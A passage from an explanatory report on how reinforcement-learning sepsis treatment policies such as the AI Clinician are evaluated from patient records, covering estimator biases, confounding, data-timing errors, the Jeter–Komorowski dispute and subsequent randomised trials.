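averaged over the next states s′. The calculation runs backwards. An analyst first fits a model that predicts survival from the state and treatment at the last decision. For the decision before, the model's target is its own prediction for the treatment that the policy would give next, and so on back to admission. A patient whose care matched the policy at hour 8 but not at hour 4 still contributes to the estimate.

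Estimating harm with a model requires the model to be accurate for the treatments the policy chooses, including those clinicians seldom gave, and the state must include everything relevant from the patient's past. The policy also cannot favour a treatment much more than clinicians did, a requirement called overlap. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, bound the error of one such method by assuming a cap on π/μ, the policy's probability of choosing a treatment divided by the clinicians' probability. The cap falls towards 1 at later decisions, so a deterministic policy satisfies it only if clinicians make the same choice as the policy nearly every time at those decisions.

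Model-based estimates tend to be too optimistic. On Gottesman and colleagues' reward scale, a value of about 50 meant that every patient survived, yet their model's estimate for its own policy was about 70. Overestimation is worst when a team uses the Q-values that the algorithm produced during learning. Over about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

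Doubly robust estimators combine a model with weights. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Q(s, π(s)) + w · (R − Q(s, a)),

which is the model's prediction plus a weighted correction for its errors. In the earlier example, suppose the model predicts 80% survival on the low dose. The 20 patients who received it did 10 points better than that, and the correction of 5 × 20 × 10 / 100 brings the estimate back to 90%. The answer is right in large samples if either the model or the weights are right, which explains the name. If few patients match, there is little to correct the model with. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed to outperform clinicians under a doubly robust estimator, but the advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without a model.

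These estimators are still standard. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* used a doubly robust method with capped weights and estimated that its language-model policy exceeded the clinicians' value by 0.214 on its reward scale (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis treatments on simulated patients, argues that neither simulation nor reweighting is sufficient alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either. That holds for errors the two methods don't share, but both rely on the same records, and anything missing from those records can bias both estimates in the same direction.

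### Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

The ICU-Sepsis simulator shows how much an estimate of harm can depend on gaps in the records. Its designers built it from MIMIC-III, with 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations appear more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, they had to assume an outcome. By default, a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in that state, but the simulator can also be set to treat every rare treatment as fatal.

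Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, use the estimates from these two rules as the ends of an interval. The fatal rule always gives a lower bound on survival. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rare treatments are no better than common ones. Without that assumption, the upper bound is calculated by assuming that every rare treatment cures the patient.

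| Policy | Lowest possible survival | Highest, if rare treatments are no better | Highest without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | 42% | 78% | 89% |
| Random choice | 1% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| A learned policy (conservative Q-learning) | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| Best policy limited to common treatments | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The default rule makes a policy of random doses look as good as the clinicians. Among pairs of policies where at least one uses rare treatments, Alif and colleagues could tell which was better in only 6.6% of cases without assumptions, and in 46.3% when they assumed the rival's rare treatments had no hidden benefit. They checked the method on a separate sepsis simulator whose behaviour they knew. None of 152,237 conclusions was wrong when they used the true effects of the common treatments, but about one conclusion in ten was wrong when they estimated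 those effects from data, as they would have to for any real hospital.

### Why more data does not cure confounding

Every estimator described so far assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show how badly a small violation of this assumption can distort the estimate. In a medical version, half of the patients are sturdy and will survive, the other half will die, and treatment has no effect. Doctors can sense who is sturdy but don't record it, and at each decision they treat 52% of the sturdy patients and 48% of the others.

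True survival is 50% under any policy. With one treatment decision, the estimated survival for always treating is 52%. With 18 decisions, the estimates are 81% for always treating and 19% for never treating, because patients who happen to receive treatment every time are mostly sturdy. Adding patients narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimates.

A dataset can also lose distinctions that clinicians recorded if it merges different patient histories into one record, as when a sepsis study sorts patients into a few hundred states. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that, for a single decision, such data determine a policy's value only if the ratio π/μ, the policy's probability of choosing a treatment divided by the clinicians', is the same for all the histories merged together. Otherwise, adding more patients can't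 recover the policy's value.

Sepsis records contain plausible confounders of this kind. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because the patient is improving, and sometimes because the family and the team have chosen comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that intensive-care data often have no label distinguishing these cases. An algorithm that imitates the recorded decisions could therefore learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients in deep shock. A test of how closely it reproduces clinicians' choices would not catch the error.

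Since confounding cannot be ruled out from the data, Namkoong and colleagues ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. They define a number Γ that limits how far an unrecorded factor can multiply the odds of choosing one treatment over another. A Γ of 1 means no confounding, and Γ is about 1.2 for the doctors' choices in the toy example. The analyst then finds the worst value the policy could have, given the data and that limit.

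If confounding affects just one decision, a crude lower bound on survival is the estimate divided by Γ. When Γ is 1.2, an estimated survival of 85% has a lower bound of 71%, so mortality could be 29% instead of 15%. Applying the same correction at all 18 decisions would divide the estimate by 1.2¹⁸, or about 27, and leave a lower bound of 3%.

Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter bound for cases where only one decision is confounded. They tested it on simulated sepsis patients whose doctors used unrecorded information when deciding whether to start antibiotics. Early antibiotics remained the better choice up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 under the crude bound. This is a strong result for antibiotics at admission. It assumes that staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements, which is much harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors because a doctor looks at the patient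 before every change of dose.

The E-value is a simpler check. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. In the vasopressin study that Murray and colleagues examined, the E-value was 1.46, a level that an unrecorded factor such as control of the infection could plausibly reach. Choosing a plausible Γ or judging an E-value is a medical decision.

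### Errors from the analyst's own choices

Importance weights require the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment, which the analyst has to estimate. Small errors in these estimates multiply over successive decisions. If the true probability is 0.80 at each decision and the estimate is 0.74, the weight after 18 decisions is about four times its correct value. In a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of only 0.06 in these probabilities could make a policy's estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

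In real sepsis data, a neural network used to estimate clinicians' choices assigned about 43% of its probability to the wrong treatments for patients with the most severe organ failure, while a method that looked up similar patients assigned 20%. For the mildest cases, the figures were 21% and 13%. The benchmark for "wrong" also came from looking up similar patients, which may favor the second method, but both methods did worse on the sickest patients, for whom a bad dose is most dangerous.

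The estimate also depends on how the reward is designed. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% across reward designs, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. A manufacturer could therefore report lives saved or lives lost by choosing a different design. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with sepsis data, found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones under particular rewards and evaluation methods.

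In Rhee's stroke study, the learned policy appeared to improve on physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002), and the approximate E-value was 18, so unrecorded confounding seemed an unlikely explanation. The reward depended on early deterioration and on disability three months later. Rhee then replaced it with the difference between each patient's actual outcome and the outcome predicted from their condition on arrival. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. With exact learning and evaluation, the gain would have stayed the same, because the same patients arrive in the same condition under either policy. The drop therefore suggests that the fitted models had attributed some of the effect of initial severity to treatment. An E-value cannot detect this error because it concerns only unrecorded confounding, and severity was recorded.

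Deaths can also distort a reward based on organ failure scores, because patients who die early stop contributing their bad scores. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard estimators are biased when records end for reasons related to the outcome. Records may also omit treatments. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it in MIMIC-III, using a measure of organ failure on which lower is better. A conventional estimator gave 66.3 and 67.2, with overlapping intervals. One that allowed for unrecorded treatments gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals far apart. Neither estimator's intervals include the uncertainty about which assumption is right.

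### High-confidence lower bounds

A cautious hospital might ignore the central estimate of a policy's value and use the policy only if the 95% lower confidence bound was above the value of usual care. The idea is sound, but the bound can be too low to be useful.

The earlier deterministic policy, with 80% agreement over 18 decisions, matches 306 of the 17,000 patients. Each matching patient has a weight of 1/0.8¹⁸, or about 56, and the rest have a weight of zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guaranteed bound for any average of values within known limits, puts the lower bound 52 percentage points below the estimate, so an estimated survival of 85% has a lower bound of 33%.

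Other methods, such as the bootstrap, give tighter bounds by assuming more. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing patients and measures how much the estimate varies. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) reports bootstrap bounds together with effective sample sizes for 14,971 sepsis patients. Both are necessary because if there are only 25 patients whose treatment matched the policy, and none of them had a certain complication, resampling those 25 will never produce it. A lower bound also accounts only for chance variation, so confounding can push the true value below it however much data there is.

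### When care happened to resemble the recommendation

Many studies report a concordance comparison, which is easier to understand. They sort patients by how closely their care matched the policy's recommendations, then compare outcomes. If the patients with the closest match did best, the policy appears to be good.

VentPilot is a system that recommends ventilator settings. *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, describes the VentPilot study published that October. The developers built the system from the records of 3,002 adults, then validated it on the records of 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and, as an external test, 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. After weighting, patients whose care more closely resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free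 days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

Nobody received care guided by VentPilot, so these figures don't measure the effect of using it. Bihorac suggests that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. An invented example shows how large a difference in mortality this can produce. Suppose 500 patients have mild illness with 5% mortality and 500 have severe illness with 35%, and the choice of treatment doesn't affect either group. Clinicians agree with the algorithm in 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones.

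| | Mild | Severe | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care matched the recommendation | 400 | 200 | 90 | 15% |
| Care differed | 100 | 300 | 110 | 27.5% |

Mortality is 12.5 percentage points lower among patients whose treatment matches the recommendation, even though the recommendations are worthless. Weighting by severity removes this gap only if the records capture severity fully. Agreement may also result from recovery, since treatment and recommendation have less room to differ once a patient needs little support.

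Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated the problem using records of real sepsis patients. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose a learned policy recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the two matched. But a policy of random doses and a policy of never treating anyone produced curves of the same shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

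*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* reports that treatments with higher Q-values were associated with less kidney injury in 15,835 operations. A Q-value depends on the patient's state as well as the treatment, so a low Q-value may mean that the patient was already in trouble. New data does not help if the comparison stays the same. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is a protocol for a study that follows new patients, and its primary endpoint is the system's agreement with clinicians' ventilator settings. High agreement would mean that the system is close to usual care, but it would not show whether patients do better with the system's settings where the two differ.

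VentPilot's developers also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured their system over clinicians. This is better evidence than the concordance comparison because it estimates the value of following the policy. But the estimate is in units of reward, not days, and it still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the clinicians' choices.

### Rare harms

Suppose a policy's recommendations cause respiratory failure in 1 patient in 1,000. Among the 306 patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout, the expected number of cases is 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is 74%. Even if there are none, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 matching patients without a single case, which would require records of about 166,000 sepsis patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require records of about 1.7 million.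 By comparison, MIMIC-IV covers 65,366 intensive-care patients with every kind of illness.

Pooling records from several hospitals could supply enough patients, but it would not make the estimate accurate enough. If 5% of patients develop respiratory failure under usual care, an extra 1 in 1,000 raises the rate to 5.1%. A bias of just 2% of that rate, or 0.1 percentage points, would be enough to hide the increase or create a false one. Estimates of average mortality have the same bias, but a benefit of several percentage points might still be detectable.

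The records are also least informative about the policy's most dangerous recommendations, because clinicians avoided those treatments. Alif and colleagues' bounds show that this affects estimates of rare harm much more than estimates of average survival. If 1% of patients would receive at least one treatment that clinicians almost never gave, the missing outcomes make average survival uncertain by at most 1 percentage point, which is less than the other errors in most sepsis studies. But those treatments could kill anywhere from 0 to 10 in every 1,000 patients, so the records cannot show whether the policy meets a limit of 1 death in 1,000.

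## How were the sepsis policies built, and what errors have been found in them?

Most sepsis policies are based on the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its four-hour steps and grid of 25 dose pairs became the field's usual set-up. Its developers estimated that its treatment choices were far better than those of the doctors in the records. Critics soon objected to its reward, patient states and evaluation, and later work found that the four-hour steps can put cause and effect in the wrong order.

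### How the AI Clinician works

The developers built the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 from eRI, a second American database, owned by the device manufacturer Philips. All the patients were adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Record-keeping in eRI was uneven, so the developers dropped 331 of its 459 intensive-care units.

For each patient, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps. Within each step they averaged or summed 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. Two more states represented death and discharge.

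Each drug had five dose levels, one for no dose and four that each covered a quarter of the doses clinicians had given. The top fluid level therefore began at 530 mL per four hours, about a quarter of the threshold that Sun and Tang later used.

The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. In MIMIC-III, survival meant being alive after 90 days. The eRI database doesn't include 90 days of follow-up, so survival there meant leaving hospital alive.

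Next, the developers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. If 40 patients in one state received a certain dose pair and 10 of them were in a second state four hours later, the probability of that move is 25%. They discarded moves that occurred fewer than five times. The resulting table works as a simulated intensive-care unit, in which an algorithm called policy iteration can find the best treatment for every state. The algorithm starts with random treatments, calculates the value of each state under them, switches each state to the treatment with the highest expected value, and repeats until no treatment changes.

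The finished policy is optimal for the table, so how well it works for patients depends on how well the table describes them. The table is based on little data. The 13,666 admissions used for training had about 14 steps each, an average of roughly 263 steps per state, or 10 or 11 for each of a state's 25 treatments.

The grouping into states also depends on chance, so the developers repeated the process 500 times with different random selections of patients. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the 20% of MIMIC-III patients they had left out, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Using a lower bound guards against overestimating a policy's value, but picking the best of 500 makes overestimation more likely. If 500 equally good policies had independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, the top score would on average be about three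 standard deviations too high. The developers then tested the chosen policy on eRI, which removes this source of overestimation but not a bias that the estimator has in both databases.

### What the developers claimed

In eRI, the AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. These values are easier to judge when converted to mortality rates. A full record has 18 steps, and a patient who survives them scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, after discounting. At eRI's actual hospital mortality of 16.4%, the average score would be about 57, which agrees with the clinicians' value. An average of 84.5 would mean that practically no patients died. If the patients who carried most of the weight in the estimate had shorter records, the implied mortality would be higher, but it could not exceed 7.75%, less than half the actual rate.

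Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. It seems unlikely that better dosing of two old treatments would at least halve those deaths. More likely, the estimate rests mostly on patients who were going to survive anyway.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in eRI were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% that the policy would have recommended. When a clinician's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four. The median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, more than the dose that the invented woman with pneumonia received at hour 4.

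The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. This is a concordance comparison, with the weaknesses already described, and the developers later pointed out a further flaw. They had averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

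### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

In February 2019, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reported an attempt to reproduce the system and warned that it could cause great harm if hospitals used it. A month later, the developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients.

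For most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues thought this suggested a fault in the model or its evaluation. The developers replied that only the healthiest patients had treatment that matched such a policy, the same effect Gottesman and colleagues had found.

The explanation is correct, but it doesn't make the evaluation reliable, because the developers used the same estimator to choose the AI Clinician from the 500 candidates and to produce its headline score. They had softened the policy to give its recommended treatment a 99% probability, which keeps every patient in the estimate. The remaining 1% was spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, so a single treatment that differs from the recommendation still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

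Komorowski and colleagues also argued that a bias towards healthy patients would have made the AI Clinician recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This doesn't follow, because a policy can recommend plenty of treatment and still match mostly the patients who were going to survive. Jeter and colleagues wrongly describe importance sampling as part of the training. The developers used it only to choose and evaluate policies they had already learned from the table.

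The AI Clinician received a reward only for patient survival, not for correcting blood pressure, even though fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours. Jeter and colleagues reproduced the policy and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch while their version recommended no treatment. They also feared that it would recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

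The developers objected that one patient is weak evidence and that the policy was not theirs. Jeter and colleagues had used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs and 40% of whom died, and had divided it into one-hour steps. The patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours with little or no extra vasopressor, so something relevant was probably missing from the record. On the reward, the developers cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival.

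That is a good reason not to reward blood pressure for its own sake. But an algorithm rewarded only for survival must learn the danger of low pressure from deaths that come days or weeks later, and it had 10 or 11 examples of each treatment to learn from. The developers conceded that the system "could have learnt some incorrect decisions".

**The AI Clinician's states were coarse.** Each state describes only a patient's last four hours, without any trend. Jeter and colleagues argued that rapid deterioration, which is rare in the data but urgent, would almost disappear from the model. They also complained that nobody had checked how well the table of moves between states fitted real patients.

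To check the table, the developers used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, and the average record was 14.5 steps long, against an actual 14.4. But the table was made by counting what happened under clinicians' treatments, so it ought to reproduce the average result of those treatments. The check does not show what would happen under the AI Clinician's policy.

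**Some recommendations were rare in the records.** The developers said they had limited the policy to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. But in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

With 263 steps in an average state, 5% is about 13 examples. If ten treatments each have 13 examples and a true survival rate of 80%, there is a 43% chance that at least one will show no deaths. An algorithm that selects the best-looking treatment will then choose it. Excluding very rare treatments prevents the worst of these errors, but many small samples remain, and the algorithm can still choose a treatment that did well by chance.

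In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended, but in eRI, the second database, a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres seemed to make no difference to mortality. Jeter and colleagues considered this a failure of external validation. The developers attributed the difference partly to the small MIMIC-III test set of 3,417 patients and partly to uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does harm. Both explanations are plausible, but if the second explanation is right, the data give little support for the policy's precise fluid doses.

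Some of Jeter and colleagues' other criticisms were weaker. They calculated an implausible 83.5% rate of sepsis in eRI by leaving out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection. The developers put the rate at about 10.4%. Jeter and colleagues also argued that two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the AI Clinician. But whether to start a drug is one of the harder decisions in intensive care, and their cohort, in which everyone received both drugs, cannot be used to study it.

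### Doses paired with the wrong measurements

Cutting a patient's record into four-hour windows produces a table in which each row contains the average measurements for one window and the doses given during it. The natural way to use a row, with its measurements as the state and its doses as the action, trains the algorithm on information from the future that it won't have at the bedside. A doctor choosing a dose at 08:00 does not know what the patient's average blood pressure will be between 08:00 and noon, and part of that average is the result of the dose. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) is about the misalignment that causes it.

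In 2019, Jeter and colleagues had already described a case in which a patient's blood pressure drops sharply, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within four hours. The data row for those four hours then shows a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, so the algorithm may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

The usual remedy is to pair each dose with the measurements from the window before it, as Sun and Tang do, so that the algorithm has only information a doctor could have had. But this can create a different error. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady at 72 mmHg until 08:00. It drops to 50 at 09:00, a doctor starts norepinephrine at 09:15, and hourly readings of 70 and 72 follow. The average for the window from 08:00 to noon is 66.

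| | Pressure before the dose | Pressure after the dose |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 | 70 |
| Dose paired with the same window | 66 | 72 |
| Dose paired with the window before | 72 | 66 |

The doctor gave norepinephrine because the patient's blood pressure had dropped, but in the last row the pressure appears to have been normal when the drug was given and to have fallen as a result.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin, for which the trigger is easy to identify. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, they found about 41,000 occasions when a nurse or doctor changed the insulin rate in the appropriate direction after a high or low glucose reading. When they divided the records into windows and paired each dose with the window before, more than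 70% of these reactions appeared in reverse order.

The figure is high because staff react quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. If windows start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Vasopressors also act within minutes, so sepsis records should contain many such reversals, although Frost and colleagues did not count them.

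### What the wrong timing does to a policy

To test whether these distortions matter, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests of insulin systems. A trained program acted as a competent but imperfect clinician, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on its records, either with the original timing or with the records divided into regular time steps, and let each resulting policy treat six new virtual patients. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and timing.

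Two of the three algorithms tried to improve on the simulated clinician, and the third only imitated the clinician. When trained on records with the original timing, the first two outperformed the clinician. When trained on records grouped into four-hour windows, all three did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original records. After training on the windowed data, nearly all of the imitating algorithm's treatment episodes ended early because the virtual patient's glucose had become extremely low or high.

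Fitted Q-evaluation, the standard evaluation, did not detect the damage. It was reasonably accurate on the records with their original timing. On the windowed records, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, because the training and evaluation data contained the same distortions. A team that saw only the estimate might have started a clinical trial of a policy worse than current practice.

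The 60% figure can't be transferred to sepsis. The simulated clinician made a decision at least every two hours, so a four-hour window always merged several decisions, while fluid rates in a stable patient may stay the same for much longer. The intervals between decisions were also random, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may exaggerate the effect. Still, the experiment shows that retrospective evaluation can miss a serious error of this type, and that finding doesn't depend on the disease.

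Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from health records, published between 2016 and 2026, and found that 43 had cut the data into regular time steps. This does not necessarily make all 43 policies unsafe, because the damage depends on how fast the condition changes and how long the steps are. But 45 of the 50 studies relied on retrospective evaluation alone, which could not show whether the time steps had made a policy unsafe. Three studies tested a policy in a prospective human trial.

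Komorowski and colleagues had considered one timing problem in 2018. Databases record a blood test at the time staff take the sample, hours before the result is available, so the AI Clinician had some results earlier than the doctors did. When they delayed the slow tests by four hours, the policy's estimated value remained about 85. This suggests that the early results did not greatly raise the estimate. It does not show whether the windows had distorted the relation between pressure and dose.

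### Would shorter steps help?

The AI Clinician's developers admitted that its four-hour time step was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length and converted each policy's doses so that they could test it on records with a different step length. They selected a separate policy for each combination of the policy's step length and the records' step length. The actual survival rate, and therefore the value of the clinicians' policy, was 94.1%.

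| Step used in learning | Estimated survival on one-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Estimated survival on four-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.9% (92.7 to 96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% (94.1 to 98.0) | 47 | 94.9% (92.7 to 96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% (94.0 to 99.4) | 26 | 94.9% (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 |
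| 8 hours | 93.3% (91.6 to 96.4) | 50 | 94.4% (92.0 to 96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. The evidence is modest, because all the intervals within each column overlap and only one of the eight lies entirely above the clinicians' 94.1%, by a few hundredths of a point. The four-hour policy has the highest estimate on one-hour records but also the smallest effective sample, so its lead may be due to chance. On two-hour records, its estimate was 91.4%, nearly three points below the clinicians'.

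Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. One-hour steps give each patient four times as many decisions as four-hour steps, and the effective sample size fell from about 160 to about 50 or less. A team that shortens its steps to reduce timing errors is therefore less certain how well the policy works.

Frost and colleagues recommend instead keeping the actual times of decisions and using a model that allows the interval between decisions to vary. In their simulator, this approach produced the best policies and trustworthy estimates. Only one of the 50 studies they reviewed had explicitly modelled irregular intervals.

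### What newer policies changed

Later teams mostly kept the basic design and replaced the parts that critics had criticized. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues addressed rare treatments with a system that offers several options instead of one, estimates its confidence in each and marks those that seldom occur in the data. They also found the bias against aggressive treatment that Gottesman and colleagues had observed and developed a method to reduce it.

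Another common change is to use a more conservative algorithm, which lowers the estimated value of treatments with little data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such a policy for steroids. It makes a decision every 24 hours, an interval six times as long as the AI Clinician's. The longer interval makes the data more complete, but the policy's developers warn that it may miss a rapid fall in blood pressure or an increase in vasopressors. They present the policy as a source of hypotheses, not a treatment rule.

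Other teams added rewards for short-term progress, as Jeter and colleagues had wanted. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* bases its reward on known causes of death and indicators in treatment guidelines. OVISS, the vasopressin policy that Murray and colleagues examined, deducts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues object that no data support these numbers and that the small rewards can add up. Ignoring the discount, 20 dose reductions offset one death, so a policy could score well by lowering norepinephrine often, whether or not that helped the patient. Rewarding only survival gives the algorithm too little guidance, but adding intermediate rewards requires someone to decide how much each counts relative to a death.

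It is hard to tell whether these changes have produced better policies. *Position* criticises the lack of a standard measure. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, several later teams used different doubly robust methods, and others relied on models. So a higher score in a newer study may come from the policy, the reward scale or the estimator.

### Policies that copy the withdrawal of treatment

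Newer policies can still learn from comfort-care records to withdraw vasopressors. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao presented *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026. They test policies by changing a patient measurement, such as lactate, and checking whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines would suggest.

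Auditors examined two policies trained on MIMIC-III. One, the Medical Decision Transformer, recommended less vasopressor as lactate rose, which is the wrong direction for a patient in worsening shock. The auditors link this error to records of comfort care and say that fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect it. The other policy, which used restricted actions and a conservative algorithm, responded consistently.

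This kind of audit is easy to run and doesn't require estimating survival. But a patient with altered lactate and everything else unchanged may not resemble any real patient, and a dose that changes in the right direction can still be much too high or too low. The audit also uses guidelines as its standard, so it might count an improvement on them as a fault.

The AI Clinician's developers anticipated this problem and excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. Their rule removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer on them at the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. Because the rule depends on the outcome, it creates a new bias. It also removes patients who died within a day of a doctor stopping the drug too early, while keeping those who came off it and survived. Stopping vasopressors therefore looks safer in the remaining data than it was, and an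 algorithm could learn to stop them too soon.

### Errors that a list of clinical hazards would miss

A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 keeps a risk management file. If clinicians write its list of hazards, they will probably include too much fluid, too little vasopressor and sudden changes of dose. Those are the right dangers to look for at the bedside, but the list could miss several of the errors above. These arise earlier, in preparing the data or designing the reward, and don't always lead to a dose that looks dangerous.

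| Error | Would a check of recommendations against the hazard list find it? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Doses paired with the wrong measurements | Only if the check uses the original readings and their times | Compare a sample of processed records with the originals |
| Small rewards that outweigh a death | Not if each dose looks ordinary | Calculate how many small rewards equal one death |
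| Recommendation based on a few lucky patients | Not if the dose is conventional | Count the records behind each recommendation |
| Withdrawal of treatment copied from comfort care | Yes, if the list includes falling doses in worsening shock | Alter lactate or blood pressure and observe the dose |
| Patients excluded because of their outcome | No | Repeat the training with a different exclusion rule |

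The timing error is the most troublesome of these for a risk file because it also affects the check for hazards. Suppose the list of hazards includes "no vasopressor while mean arterial pressure is below 65", and the manufacturer estimates how often this would happen by running the policy on old records in four-hour steps. The patient whose pressure fell to 50 has an average of 66 for that window, so if the policy recommends no vasopressor for her, the manufacturer counts no hazard. Its estimate of P₁, the probability of a hazardous situation, will then be too low, even though the clinicians described the hazard correctly.

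A block on dangerous doses can prevent the policy from leaving a pressure of 50 untreated if it uses live readings, but it does not correct the wrong relation between pressure and dose that the policy has learned. The policy will still apply that relation to every patient whose readings stay within the permitted range. Correcting it requires preparing the data again, retraining the policy, and then redoing all the earlier estimates of its benefit and harm.

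## Did randomised trials confirm what the sepsis policies recommended?

They did not. Two large randomised trials reported in 2026 tested strategies close to the policies' general advice, and neither found a benefit on its main outcome. One compared earlier with later vasopressin, and the OVISS policy recommends earlier use. The other compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors, which the AI Clinician tended to recommend, with more fluid and later vasopressors. Each trial applied one strategy to everyone in a group, so neither tested a policy that adapts treatment to the patient. Even so, the results make the large benefits that researchers had estimated from patient records hard to believe.

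### What OVISS recommended

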